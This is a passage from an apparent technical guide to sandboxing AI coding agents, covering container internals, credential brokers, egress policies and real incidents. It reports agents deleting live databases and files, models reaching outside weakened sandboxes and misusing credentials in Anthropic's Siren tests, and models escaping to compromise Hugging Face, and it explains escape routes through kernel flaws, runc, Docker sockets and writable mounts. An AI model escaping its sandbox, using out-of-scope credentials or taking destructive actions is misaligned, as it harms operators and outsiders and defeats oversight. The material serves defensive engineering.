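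Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

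The two accounts of the December outage sound more opposed than they are. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, and The Decoder quotes the company as calling it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Together, the accounts describe an agent that worked with an engineer's excessive permissions and made a drastic change. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the change by hand, but that doesn't show that a person would have. On that question, the company said only that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools.

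Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for production access, which means a second person has to agree before anyone, or any agent, can act on the live system. This requirement would have applied to Kiro's change and to the deletion at PocketOS, neither of which would have been covered by code review.

A dispute over outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 shows how a human check can fail. Fortune reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that AI-written code had caused none of the outages, and that in the only one involving an AI tool, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal page. If Amazon's account is correct, the engineer could have stopped the tool's mistake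 from reaching the live system but didn't catch it.

Reviewers are best at catching faults that are visible in the text and that they know how to test, such as a day's interest that comes out 365 times too high. The lending service can improve its chances of catching a fault by requiring a separate approval for each migration, with the expected effect on a few sample customers written out. The reviewer then sees a figure of 342 ether, which is much harder to overlook than a missing division.

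### Test credentials, pipelines without secrets and database branches

The simplest way to prevent harm while the agent is working is to give it credentials that only work on test systems. If the lending service's settings file had held a password for a test database, the agent's test command would have deleted and restored three invented customers. The live database has to reject the test password, because a separate password isn't enough if it opens the same server with the same rights. A staging system also doesn't protect production if the two share a volume, which the PocketOS agent failed to check.

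Test credentials also fail to protect production if the agent can reach a live one. PocketOS's agent was working in staging and used a forgotten token to get into production. Teams therefore have to search developers' machines repeatedly for old tokens and settings files, because people create new ones whenever they are in a hurry. Keeping live credentials outside the agent's sandbox is more dependable. For agents that need to manage hosting, Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens for projects the user has selected and leaves none on the disk. The connection limits the agent to a fixed list of actions, but the agent can still choose the wrong one in a project it is allowed to change, so the claim that this makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

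The equivalent in the pipeline is to run tests on an agent's branch without any secrets and deploy from a separate job that starts only after the merge. The tests then need their own database, which the pipeline can create for each run and delete afterward. But some tests need a real outside service, such as a payment company, and a team has to replace it with an imitation or run those tests later. Cline's case shows that the jobs without secrets also must not share files with the jobs that have them.

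An empty test database misses faults that only real data triggers, such as those caused by a customer whose loan has no end date. A database branch gives the agent a realistic copy without duplicating everything, using a technique called copy-on-write. Databases store records in small blocks, and a new branch starts as a list of pointers to the original's blocks, so creating it takes little time or space. When the agent changes a record, the system writes a new version of that block for the branch alone, and production keeps using the old one. If the agent changes 1 gigabyte of a 200-gigabyte database, the branch takes up roughly 1 gigabyte of extra storage. If the lending service's test command had run on such a branch, it would have emptied the branch and left the customer records in production intact.

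A database branch starts as a copy, like a git branch, but teams rarely merge its data back. They test a migration on the branch and then run it again on the live database, which has changed in the meantime. Prisma's makers have announced a service that does this for databases they host. It tests a migration on a copy of the production database, reports the result, and can then back up the production database and run the migration there. The agent never receives the database password, only a token for requesting migrations, but it could presumably still request a bad one.

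A branch that copies production data still contains real customers' details, which an agent could leak. A team can replace them with invented ones before the agent gets access, though this makes the data somewhat less realistic. A test program may also send real emails to the addresses in the branch. If the branch and the original belong to the same hosting account, an agent with an account-wide token like the one at PocketOS could delete both.

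## What does a container sandbox protect?

A git branch leaves an agent free to run any command on the machine, while a container restricts what those commands can reach. A container is a group of processes with its own limited view of files, network connections and other processes. Unless the kernel has a flaw, an agent can't delete a folder that isn't in the container, whether by accident or on purpose. Whoever starts the container chooses which folders and passwords to put in it, and much of the protection depends on that choice.

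Processes in a container share the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. Containers are mainly a Linux technique, so on a Mac or a Windows PC, Docker normally starts a Linux virtual machine and runs the containers inside it.

### How Linux builds a container

Programs such as Docker and Podman create containers by combining several Linux kernel features that developers added at different times.

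Namespaces limit what a process can see. Ordinarily, all the processes on a Linux machine share one tree of files, one list of processes and one set of network connections. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one of these. A container with its own network namespace, for example, has its own `localhost`, the name a program uses to reach the machine it runs on. A user namespace translates account numbers, so user 0, the administrator inside the container, can be user 100000 on the host, an account that owns nothing there.

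Control groups limit how much of the host's resources a process can use. If a container's limit is 4 gigabytes of memory and the agent's tests need 5, the kernel kills a process in the container and the host's other programs keep their memory. Without such a limit, a runaway test could stall the whole machine, even if the other programs on it were hidden from the test.

Capabilities divide the powers of the administrator, who could traditionally do anything on a Unix machine. Linux has about forty of them, such as changing who owns a file, reconfiguring the network or loading new code into the kernel. Docker grants a container 14 by default, and loading kernel code isn't one of them.

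A system-call filter limits which system calls a process can make. A program makes a system call whenever it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file or start another program. Linux has more than 300 of these calls, and Docker's standard filter blocks around 44, including the one that restarts the machine. The filter can't read file names, so it can't let a program open one file but not another. The mount namespace, which determines the tree of files available to the program, has to block the second file by leaving it out of the tree.

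### What the agent sees inside

Suppose the lending service's agent works in a container with the code in `/workspace`. If the agent lists the top folder, it sees `/workspace` and the usual Linux folders for programs and settings. Those system folders come from an image, a packaged set of files from which Docker can start any number of containers. The developer's documents, browser data and other projects don't appear because nobody put them in the container.

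If the agent lists the running processes, it may see only its shell, a test program and the listing command. The shell is process 1 inside the container, though on the host it might be process 48213 in a list of several hundred. If the agent tries to stop process 48213, the kernel returns a "no such process" error.

An agent in a container can still see some facts about the host. It can read the host's kernel version, because it is using that kernel. It usually also sees the host's total memory rather than its own limit, so a program that sizes its memory use for a 64-gigabyte host may be killed when it reaches a 4-gigabyte limit.

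When the agent changes a system file, Docker writes the new version to a temporary layer on top of the image. If the agent deletes every program in `/usr/bin`, it ruins only that container, and the next container starts from the intact image. But if the developer has mounted `/workspace` from the host, the agent is working in the host's own folder rather than a copy, and any file it deletes there is deleted from the developer's disk.

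### From Bubblewrap to microVMs

The software consultancy Thoughtworks calls sandboxing "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement" in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026). The options it lists differ mainly in how much of the host they share with the agent.

The lightest sandboxes don't use a container. Bubblewrap, a small Linux program, uses the same namespaces as Docker but needs no image, because it gives the agent access to the host's own files under stricter rules. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex uses Bubblewrap to make the whole disk read-only except for the project folder and to cut off the network. On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, a part of macOS that checks a program's requests against a list of rules and blocks the forbidden ones. Bubblewrap and Seatbelt both share the host's kernel and its installed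 programs. With a read-only disk, the agent can still read whatever its user can, including private files, unless another rule hides them. Setting up namespaces takes very little time, and the agent's programs run at close to normal speed.

An ordinary container has its own system files but shares the host's kernel and any mounted folders. It usually starts in under a second once the image is on the disk. Its programs run at close to normal speed because their system calls go straight to the host's kernel. For the same reason, an agent can escape the container through a flaw in that kernel.

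Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host's kernel. This second kernel is an ordinary program that carries out most of the agent's system calls itself, using a much smaller set of calls to the host. The agent therefore has far less direct contact with the host's kernel, but its programs run more slowly. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor and that opening a file could take 216 times as long. Google has since given gVisor a faster way to open files, so the second figure is probably out of date. The slowdown matters most for jobs that open thousands of small files, such as installing packages, and hardly at all for long calculations.

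A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. To reach the host, an agent would have to break out of the guest kernel and then find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. The agent and the host still share the hardware, that software, and any folder or device the user connects. Amazon built one such system, Firecracker, to run many customers' programs on the same servers. In *Firecracker* (2020), Agache, Brooker and colleagues report that a microVM can start running a customer's code in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory beyond what the guest uses. That startup delay is negligible for an agent that works for an hour.

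Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, rejected Firecracker for a personal coding sandbox because it lacks the usual way of sharing a folder with the host, and gVisor because its GPU support is experimental. Winninger chose an ordinary virtual machine, in which each session writes its changes to a temporary layer over a fixed disk image.

Users also have to decide whether a sandbox should keep its contents. Among the tools Thoughtworks lists, Shuru starts a fresh microVM for every run, while Sprites can save an environment and return to it. A fresh start removes whatever the agent has broken, but it also removes installed packages and half-finished work. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a source-code study of 13 coding agents, describes an agent that has to redo work after each reset. DARS-Agent explores several solutions to a problem. To return to an earlier point, it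 resets its container and repeats every command up to there, so going back to step 40 means rerunning 40 commands.

### A hardened container, line by line

Winninger considers a container a weaker boundary than a virtual machine, and uses a container only when the agent needs the graphics processor, which is awkward to pass to a virtual machine. The settings are still a good example of how to make a container more secure. The container software, Podman, runs in "rootless" mode, in which an ordinary user account starts the container and no part of Podman needs administrator rights.

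- The agent runs as user 1001 in a user namespace. It isn't the administrator even inside the container, so it can't change files that belong to the system or to other accounts.
- `--read-only` makes the container's system files unchangeable. The agent can't replace `git` or `python` with an altered version that somebody runs later in the session. It also can't install system packages, so the image has to include them or the agent has to install its tools in a folder where it may write.
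- `--cap-drop=ALL` removes every capability, including the 14 that Docker would leave. An agent that edits code and runs tests rarely needs any of them.
- `--security-opt=no-new-privileges` stops a process from gaining rights by starting another program. Some programs, such as `sudo`, normally run with their owner's rights rather than the user's. With this setting, the kernel ignores that privilege, and `sudo` fails even if the agent knows the password.
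- `--pids-limit=200` allows at most 200 processes at a time. A faulty script that keeps starting copies of itself can otherwise fill the host's process table within seconds. The kernel counts threads too, so a large test suite that runs many jobs in parallel could hit the limit with nothing wrong.

Winninger also sets fixed limits on memory and processor time. The list doesn't need to include a system-call filter because Podman applies one by default.

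None of these settings protects a mounted folder, because an unprivileged user with no capabilities can still delete any file it can write to. Winninger protects the code separately, by mounting the developer's repository read-only and having the agent clone it into its own workspace. At the end of each day, the developer manually fetches the agent's branches and merges the good ones. The agent can't write to the developer's repository, so if it erased its whole workspace, the developer would lose one day of the agent's work.

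The graphics processor is the weak point. The container gets access to the NVIDIA driver for the length of a session, and Winninger accepts that the sandbox would not contain a break-in through the driver. The set-up is a prototype for one developer on one laptop. Winninger's experiment measured how well a small model finds backdoors in code, not whether an agent could escape the sandbox, so the case for these settings rests on how Linux works.

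### Which coding agents have a sandbox

Many users never set up a container and rely on whatever isolation their coding agent provides. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents. They used versions from July 2026, except for Claude Code, for which they had only a copy of the source that had circulated since March.

| Sandbox in the agent's own software | Agents | What it uses |
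|---|---|---|
| Built in | Codex | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, processes with restricted rights on Windows |
| Built in | Gemini CLI | Docker, Bubblewrap, gVisor or LXC containers on Linux, and much the same as Codex elsewhere |
| Built in | OpenHands | Containers or remote machines |
| Optional | Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt, plus git worktrees |
| Optional | Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker, Singularity or Bubblewrap |
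| Optional | Hermes | A choice of six places to run commands, including Docker and the unprotected local machine |
| None | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | Approval prompts and permission rules, in varying amounts |

A built-in sandbox isn't always switched on. Codex's is on by default, and Rombaut found that OpenHands runs all its commands in a container. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI as having no isolation, but Barbaste and colleagues count it among the sandboxed agents. They read different versions, but that probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Barbaste and colleagues had already counted it as sandboxed in their April edition, written at about the same time as Rombaut's study. Most likely, users have to turn Gemini CLI's sandbox on, and Rombaut classified the program by what it does when they don't. Anyone who relies on the sandbox may want to check the setting.

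An agent's size is a poor guide to whether it has an operating-system sandbox. Hermes and OpenCode each have well over half a million lines of code and no such sandbox of their own. Before adding them to the study, Barbaste and colleagues suspected a connection, because in April the two largest agents were also the two with sandboxes for several operating systems. They now treat a sandbox as a choice that takes thousands of lines of code to implement.

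Pi's developers deliberately leave out a built-in sandbox. They argue in the documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Users who want isolation can add an extension, including one that runs a microVM. The argument has some merit, since "sandbox" in OpenCode's source code, for example, means a git worktree, which wouldn't block any commands. But if a user never installs such an extension, the agent has full access to their account.

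When Hermes works directly on the user's machine, it checks each command against 47 dangerous patterns. In a container it skips this check, because a destructive command can only ruin the container. It still checks commands if the user has mounted a folder from the host.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the story as an allegation, and the post has since disappeared, so the details depend on one person's account. The fullest version is Internetua's *«Я щось зламав»* ('I broke something', 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Fadilpašić (2026).

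The project analysed historical prices of stock options. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair tasks went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy called the "mirror", and it began by clearing out the old one. But 614 of the mirror's folders were junctions, Windows folders that point to another place on the disk, and they pointed to the live project. According to Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the clean-up script itself, and the script didn't recognise junctions, so it followed them and deleted the files it found. Of the roughly 55,550 files it deleted, only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

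The agent told the developer afterwards, "I broke something". The script had also destroyed most of the project's Git data. Git could still list thousands of file names because the index survived, but the stored contents and history were gone. Reddit users pointed out that a copy on a server such as GitHub would have saved both.

The developer did have a form of isolation, a separate folder and an instruction to stay in it, but nothing enforced either. A container could have done so, depending on what the developer mounted:

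| Folders in the container | What the clean-up script could delete |
|---|---|
| The mirror only | The mirror. The links lead nowhere, because the live project doesn't exist inside the container |
| The mirror, with the live project read-only | The mirror. The kernel refuses to delete the live files |
| The mirror and the live project, both writable | Both, including the 48,218 live files |

The middle arrangement would have suited this job best, because the tests presumably used the links to read live data without copying it. With only the mirror in the container, the tests would have failed for lack of data. A hurried developer might then have mounted the entire project folder as writable to clear the errors, and would have lost the same files even though the container worked correctly. The table also needs checking on Windows, where the software that passes a folder to a Linux container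 may handle junctions in its own way. It is worth testing the set-up first with a link to a folder of worthless files.

A Bubblewrap or Seatbelt sandbox would also have blocked the deletion if the live project was outside the writable folder, because both check a file's actual location rather than the link to it. Neither runs natively on Windows, so this developer would probably have needed a Linux environment to use Claude Code's optional sandbox.

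A container gives clearer protection against a command with a wrong path. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis of another Claude Code accident, in which the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three paths are project folders, but the last is the user's home directory, and the command deleted most of what was on the user's Mac. In a container, `~/` would have meant the container's own home directory, which normally contains nothing of value. The command would still have deleted the three project folders if they were mounted as writable, but Git could have restored whatever the user had committed.

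### The lending service's reset fails

The lending service's agent was working on a clean git branch, but it still erased the customer database because a forgotten settings file contained the live database's address and password. The company now runs the agent in a container and follows Winninger's arrangement for the code.

1. The developer mounts a fresh clone of the repository read-only, without the untracked settings file. The agent clones it again into its own workspace and checks out `daily-interest`.
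2. The agent writes the new interest formula and runs the usual test command, which again begins by resetting the database.
3. The command finds no settings file and falls back on its standard address, a database on `localhost`. In the container's network namespace, that means the container itself, where no database is running. The command stops with "connection refused".
4. The agent reports that it can't run the tests.

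The live database has received no request. To reset it, the command would have needed both its address and its password, and the container had neither. An agent that guessed the address would still need the password. The container also lacks the administrator's key for the smart contract, so the 500 ether are as safe as the customer records.

A better way to fix the failed test is to start an empty test database in a second container and give the agent the database's address. Copying the developer's settings file into the agent's container is the quickest fix, but it brings back the live password and most of the original danger.

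A wrong interest formula can run in the sandbox without harming anybody, but the container doesn't detect the mistake, so the developer who fetches the branch still has to review the code.

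## How can an agent in a container reach the host or use live credentials?

The container protected the lending service's customer database because it didn't hold the live password and the agent couldn't reach the rest of the host. But an agent can escape a container through a flaw in the software that builds containers or a setting that a developer chose for convenience. If somebody has put a live credential in the container, the agent can do serious damage without escaping.

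### One kernel and one runtime for every container

All the containers on a host share one kernel, which keeps them apart and has full control of the machine. A bug in a system call that a container is allowed to use can let a program inside it take over the kernel, and therefore the host and every other container on it. Dropping capabilities makes some bugs harder to reach, but it can't contain a program that already controls the kernel, because the kernel enforces the restriction.

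Containers also share a runtime, the program that sets them up. Docker passes a new container's settings to a tool called runc, which creates the namespaces, attaches the folders, applies the restrictions and starts the first process. runc normally runs with administrator rights on the host, so an error during set-up can give the container unintended access.

A company that runs twenty agents in separate containers on one server therefore has a single point of failure for all twenty. If the lending service kept its live database on the same server, an agent that escaped its container and gained administrator rights on the host could read or delete the database's files without the database password.

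On a Mac or a Windows PC, an agent that escapes from a Docker container first arrives in the Linux virtual machine where Docker runs its containers. On a Mac, this virtual machine offers only limited protection because it can reach the user's home folder by default, so that developers can mount their projects.

### The three runc flaws of 2025

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, November 2025) disclosed three flaws in runc, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881, each of which could let an attacker break out of a container. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker could become the host's administrator, and suppliers such as Red Hat and AWS had to issue their own advisories because Docker, Kubernetes and other platforms all use runc. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) rates the severity of the second and third flaws at 7.3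 out of 10.

Updating runc fixes these flaws. AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory* lists versions up to 1.2.7, 1.3.2 and 1.4.0-rc.2 as affected, and the next release in each series contains the fixes. Sarai told suppliers privately on 16 October, which gave them almost three weeks to prepare. But Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces CVE-2025-52881 to an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw, so even people who had installed every earlier update were exposed.

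To exploit these flaws, an attacker has to influence how a container starts, which an agent usually can't do from inside a container that somebody else started. But agents often write Dockerfiles, the recipes from which Docker builds images, and a developer or a CI pipeline then builds those images on another machine. A manipulated agent could put a malicious Dockerfile in an otherwise useful pull request. The machines that build an agent's work therefore need the runc update as much as the machine where the agent runs.

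Updates don't help against flaws that nobody has reported, and AI models have become good at finding flaws. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test by the company. Escaping also requires exploiting a flaw, and models have done that too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic also reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, which the company rated a low-severity incident.

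### Writable folders, control sockets and excess privileges

A container's settings can give an agent access to the host even if there is no flaw to exploit. Three settings often do this, and each solves a real problem for the developer who chooses it.

The first way is through a host folder mounted in the container, which is writable by default according to Docker's documentation. If the folder holds a single project with a copy on GitHub, the developer can restore whatever the agent deletes. But if it is the developer's home folder, the agent can read saved passwords and change the script that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next time the developer opens one, the agent's commands run on the host with the developer's permissions. Mounting the folder read-only protects the script, but the agent can still read the passwords.

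The second is access to Docker's control socket. Docker's daemon is a background program that starts and stops containers, usually with administrator rights. Other programs send it commands through a special file called a socket. Developers sometimes mount this file in an agent's container so that the agent can build images or start a test database. The agent can then tell the daemon to start a new container with any of the host's folders, or its whole disk, mounted inside. According to Docker's security page, "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon". Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because the restriction applies to the file and not to the commands sent through it.

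The lending service's agent had reported that it couldn't run the tests without a database. If the developer mounts the control socket so the agent can start one, the service could lose its customer records by accident.

1. The agent starts a test database in a second container, as the developer intended.
2. The tests still fail because the project's settings file is missing. The agent knows the location of the developer's original project folder from an error message.
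3. It has the daemon start a third container with that folder mounted, and runs the tests there.
4. The folder still contains the forgotten settings file, so the test command empties the live customer database.

No attacker was involved, and the agent's first container worked correctly throughout.

The third problem is excess privileges. Docker's `--privileged` option gives a container every capability and access to the host's devices, including its disks, and turns off the standard system-call filter. Docker's reference manual warns that a process in such a container can take control of the host. People often use the option to run Docker inside a container or to fix a program's "permission denied" error. Such a program usually needs only one capability or device, which Docker can grant separately.

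Rootless containers, such as Winninger's, limit the damage from all three settings, because even a privileged agent that escapes has only an ordinary user's rights on the host. On a personal laptop, those rights still include access to the developer's documents, saved passwords and code.

### Why a password works as well inside a container

A container restricts processes on one machine, but a different machine usually checks any credentials they use. The token that deleted PocketOS's database would also have worked inside a container that could reach the hosting company.

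The agent could also use the lending service's administrator key to switch the smart contract to a faulty interest formula. Making the key file read-only stops the agent from altering the key, but the agent can still read the key and use it.

Credentials get into containers in several ways that are easy to miss. A developer may pass one as an environment variable, a named value that every program in the container can normally read. If someone copies a password file into a Docker image and deletes it in a later build step, the file remains in an earlier layer of the image, and anyone who has the image can extract it. A mounted home folder often contains keys for GitHub and cloud services.

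Developers can also connect the container to an SSH agent, a program on the host (unrelated to AI agents) that stores private keys and uses them to log in to other machines. The AI agent can't copy the keys, but it can use the SSH agent to log in to any machine that accepts them.

A credential with narrower permissions reduces the damage. A database account that can only read the interest table can't delete customers, wherever the agent uses it. A short lifetime helps against theft, because a token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to somebody who finds it the next day. It helps much less against the agent's own mistakes, because an agent can delete data in seconds, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed.

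### How a credential broker handles a push

A credential broker lets an agent use a service without holding the secret. It is a program outside the sandbox that receives the agent's request, checks it, adds the credential and passes it on. Anthropic's git proxy for the hosted version of Claude Code is one example. If the lending service's agent used it to push `daily-interest`, the steps would be:

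1. When the session starts, the sandbox receives a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. The real GitHub token stays outside.
2. The agent commits its formula and runs `git push`. Git sends the commits and the limited credential to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the credential, the repository and the branch.
4. The proxy replaces the limited credential with the GitHub token and forwards the push.
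5. GitHub applies the repository's own rules and returns its answer through the proxy. The agent learns whether the push succeeded but never receives the token.

An attacker who tricks the agent into printing all its credentials gets only the limited one, which GitHub doesn't accept. To use it, the attacker would have to go through the proxy, where the same checks apply. Breaking into the proxy itself would give the attacker access to the real tokens.

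The check in the third step distinguishes this proxy from one that only hides a secret. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker that added it to every request for Railway's address, the broker would have forwarded the deletion request and the database would still have been deleted. The broker would have rejected the request if it had allowed only changes to web addresses, which was the purpose Crane had created the token for.

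The broker has to interpret a request to make such a check. This is fairly easy for a git push, which specifies its branch. It is harder for a database command, since one line can change a single record or a million, and for encrypted traffic, which the broker has to decrypt first. The broker also needs to control the responses. Many services can issue new tokens on request, and if the broker permits this, the agent receives a real credential that it can use without the broker.

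### Harmful requests that a broker allows

No broker can stop an agent from misusing a permission that its task requires. The lending service's agent has to push to `daily-interest`, so the proxy will accept a commit with code that doesn't divide the yearly rate by 365, or one that changes a pipeline's job file to send out the pipeline's secrets. Both pushes go to the right repository and branch, and the harm happens afterward on another machine.

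The problem is more serious when requests take effect immediately. Suppose the company sets up a broker for the live database that lets the agent update only the interest column. The agent can't delete a customer or read an email address, but it can still write 342 ether instead of 0.1 into one customer's record and make the same mistake in all the others. The broker could catch this error by rejecting any change above a fixed amount, but that limit would miss a formula that pays everyone 6% instead of 5%.

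Manipulated agents are particularly hard to guard against because the broker receives the same request whether the user wanted it or a planted instruction caused it. The broker can ask a person to approve unusual requests, but that person needs more information than a description like "Update interest for 400 customers", which fits both the correct job and the faulty one.

### What Claude models did in weakened sandboxes

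How much a gap in a sandbox matters also depends on whether agents use it. To test this, Anthropic built Siren, which gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). According to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*), there were 26 of these sandboxes, including Docker and gVisor containers and virtual machines, all inside a stronger outer sandbox that protected real systems.

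*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic combined sandboxes and tasks with pressures such as deadlines to make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The bait was a credential, a file or an imitation of an internet service, and no scenario gave the model permission to leave the sandbox. Anthropic ran six models on the scenarios without the safeguards of its released products.

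Anthropic scored reaching outside separately from "misaligned use", which means using the outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were 0.6% to 1.6%. The misaligned use rate was 25.8% for the older Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

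Anthropic also reported figures from a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of cases, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. Faisal gives these figures alongside the Siren results, but the percentages differ because the evaluations used different scenarios and Siren's stricter measure counts only unjustified use. Both evaluations show a large improvement between Mythos 5 and the newest models.

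Anthropic isn't sure what caused the improvement, but 杨 reports that its researchers think training on examples and exercises with explicit limits may have contributed. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also cautions that the rates don't measure how often agents escape in practice. Most real sandboxes don't have both an easy way out and something tempting placed outside, though a developer's laptop with old tokens in forgotten files is fairly similar.

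When Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and gave them six rules, including one to stop and say so if a task needed something they didn't have, each model reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Many developers include such text to make an agent more persistent.

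Anthropic also tried a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, and "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions before they run. With the rules, the tool and auto mode together, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". The test can't support that, because Anthropic had deliberately weakened every wall in it, and the company says that the measures don't replace a correctly configured and updated sandbox. The scenarios also tempted the models with useful material and time pressure. An attacker's planted instructions could tell an agent to ignore the six rules, and good results against temptation don't show how the agent would respond to such instructions. The rules are worth including because they take only a few lines of text, but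 a developer who finds the control socket in an agent's container should still remove it.

### Docker's move to microVMs

Docker's first sandboxes for coding agents were containers. In early 2026 the company moved them to microVMs, mainly because coding agents often need Docker themselves to build images and start test databases. Inside an ordinary container, an agent can get Docker through the host's control socket or by running a second copy of Docker with extra privileges, and both undermine the container's isolation. According to Docker's documentation, each sandbox now has its own copy of Docker. The agent can have administrator rights there and start any number of containers, all inside the microVM.

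The change deals with some of the failures above and leaves others as they were:

| Failure | What happens in a Docker microVM |
|---|---|
| Flaw in the kernel | The agent can take over the microVM's kernel, but needs another flaw to reach the host |
| Flaw in runc | An agent that breaks out of a container is still in the microVM |
| Access to the control socket | The socket belongs to the private Docker, which can't start containers on the host |
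| Excess privileges | The agent has them only inside the microVM |
| Writable host folder | The agent can still change or delete the host's files in it |
| Live credential in the sandbox | The credential still works |
| Harmful request through a broker | The broker still forwards it |

The first four rows are a real gain, provided that nobody connects the host's own control socket to the microVM.

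Docker still shares a writable project folder with the microVM so that developers can see the agent's edits on their own machine as it works. The developer therefore has to review scripts and hooks in the folder before running them. Docker also supplies a credential broker, a proxy on the host that adds keys to the agent's outgoing requests, but it protects only the keys that the developer gives it. If the lending service's forgotten settings file is in the shared folder, the live database password is in the microVM too, and the test command can empty the customer database as it did before the company used a sandbox.

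## What happens when a sandbox's network is not closed?

A container can keep an agent away from the host's files and still let it contact any machine on the internet. Docker gives new containers outgoing network access by default because many programs need to download something. Engineers call the traffic that leaves a sandbox egress.

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real outsiders. Anthropic's test network was open by mistake, the UK's AI Security Institute had opened its network on purpose, and OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet.

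### Four egress policies

Suppose the lending service's agent tries to install a date library so that its interest formula handles leap years. The library is on a public package registry, a website where programs download other people's code. The sandbox's egress policy determines whether the agent can download it.

| Egress policy | How the agent gets the library | What the agent could still do outside |
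|---|---|---|
| None | Only if the developer has put it in the image | Nothing, unless the sandbox has a flaw |
| Approved list | From the registry, which is on the list | Misuse any site on the list |
| Intermediary service | From an internal copy of the registry | Misuse the intermediary's own connection |
| Open access | From the registry or anywhere else | Contact any public machine |

A sandbox that allows no outbound connections is the easiest to check, because any connection that succeeds is a fault. It is also the least convenient, because the developer has to add each new library by hand. The harness still has to reach the model, which usually runs on its maker's servers, so the harness must either run outside the sandbox or be allowed that one connection.

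A list of approved addresses limits where an agent can send requests, but not what it uses them for. If the company approves GitHub so that the agent can fetch libraries, the agent can also upload files to any GitHub account whose credential it has. A planted instruction could include the credential for an attacker's account, and the agent could then upload the customer list there, since GitHub is an approved address.

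An intermediary, such as a package mirror for software libraries or a web cache for web pages, fetches material for the agent, much as a credential broker does for services that need a password. The intermediary can record every request and refuse uploads. Before its incident, OpenAI gave some research sandboxes a package mirror, a web cache or both, and intended others to run without internet access.

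With open network access, the agent can read documentation, try out a payment company's test service and install whatever it needs. The operator then depends on the agent's conduct and on how well strangers have protected their systems.

### Indirect routes through a permitted service

A sandbox with no direct internet access may still be able to reach the internet through a service it is allowed to use. A package mirror, for example, has to connect to the internet to collect packages. If a flaw in the mirror lets an agent make it fetch other things, the agent can reach the internet through the mirror, and the sandbox's firewall would record only traffic to a permitted service.

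According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models reached the internet in July 2026 through a package service that their sandboxes could use, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that withholding direct access isn't enough when a sandbox can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that lead outside. The company's new design is meant to keep an agent from reaching the internet even if it takes over one sandbox, service or server.

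High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines. A virtual machine alone would not have closed a route through a package service, so OpenAI is also putting two layers of network control around these sandboxes, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, the group of servers the sandboxes run on. The layers have to be independent, because the second would add very little if an agent could switch off both with the same administrator's password. OpenAI therefore wants technical controls that stop a sandbox or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

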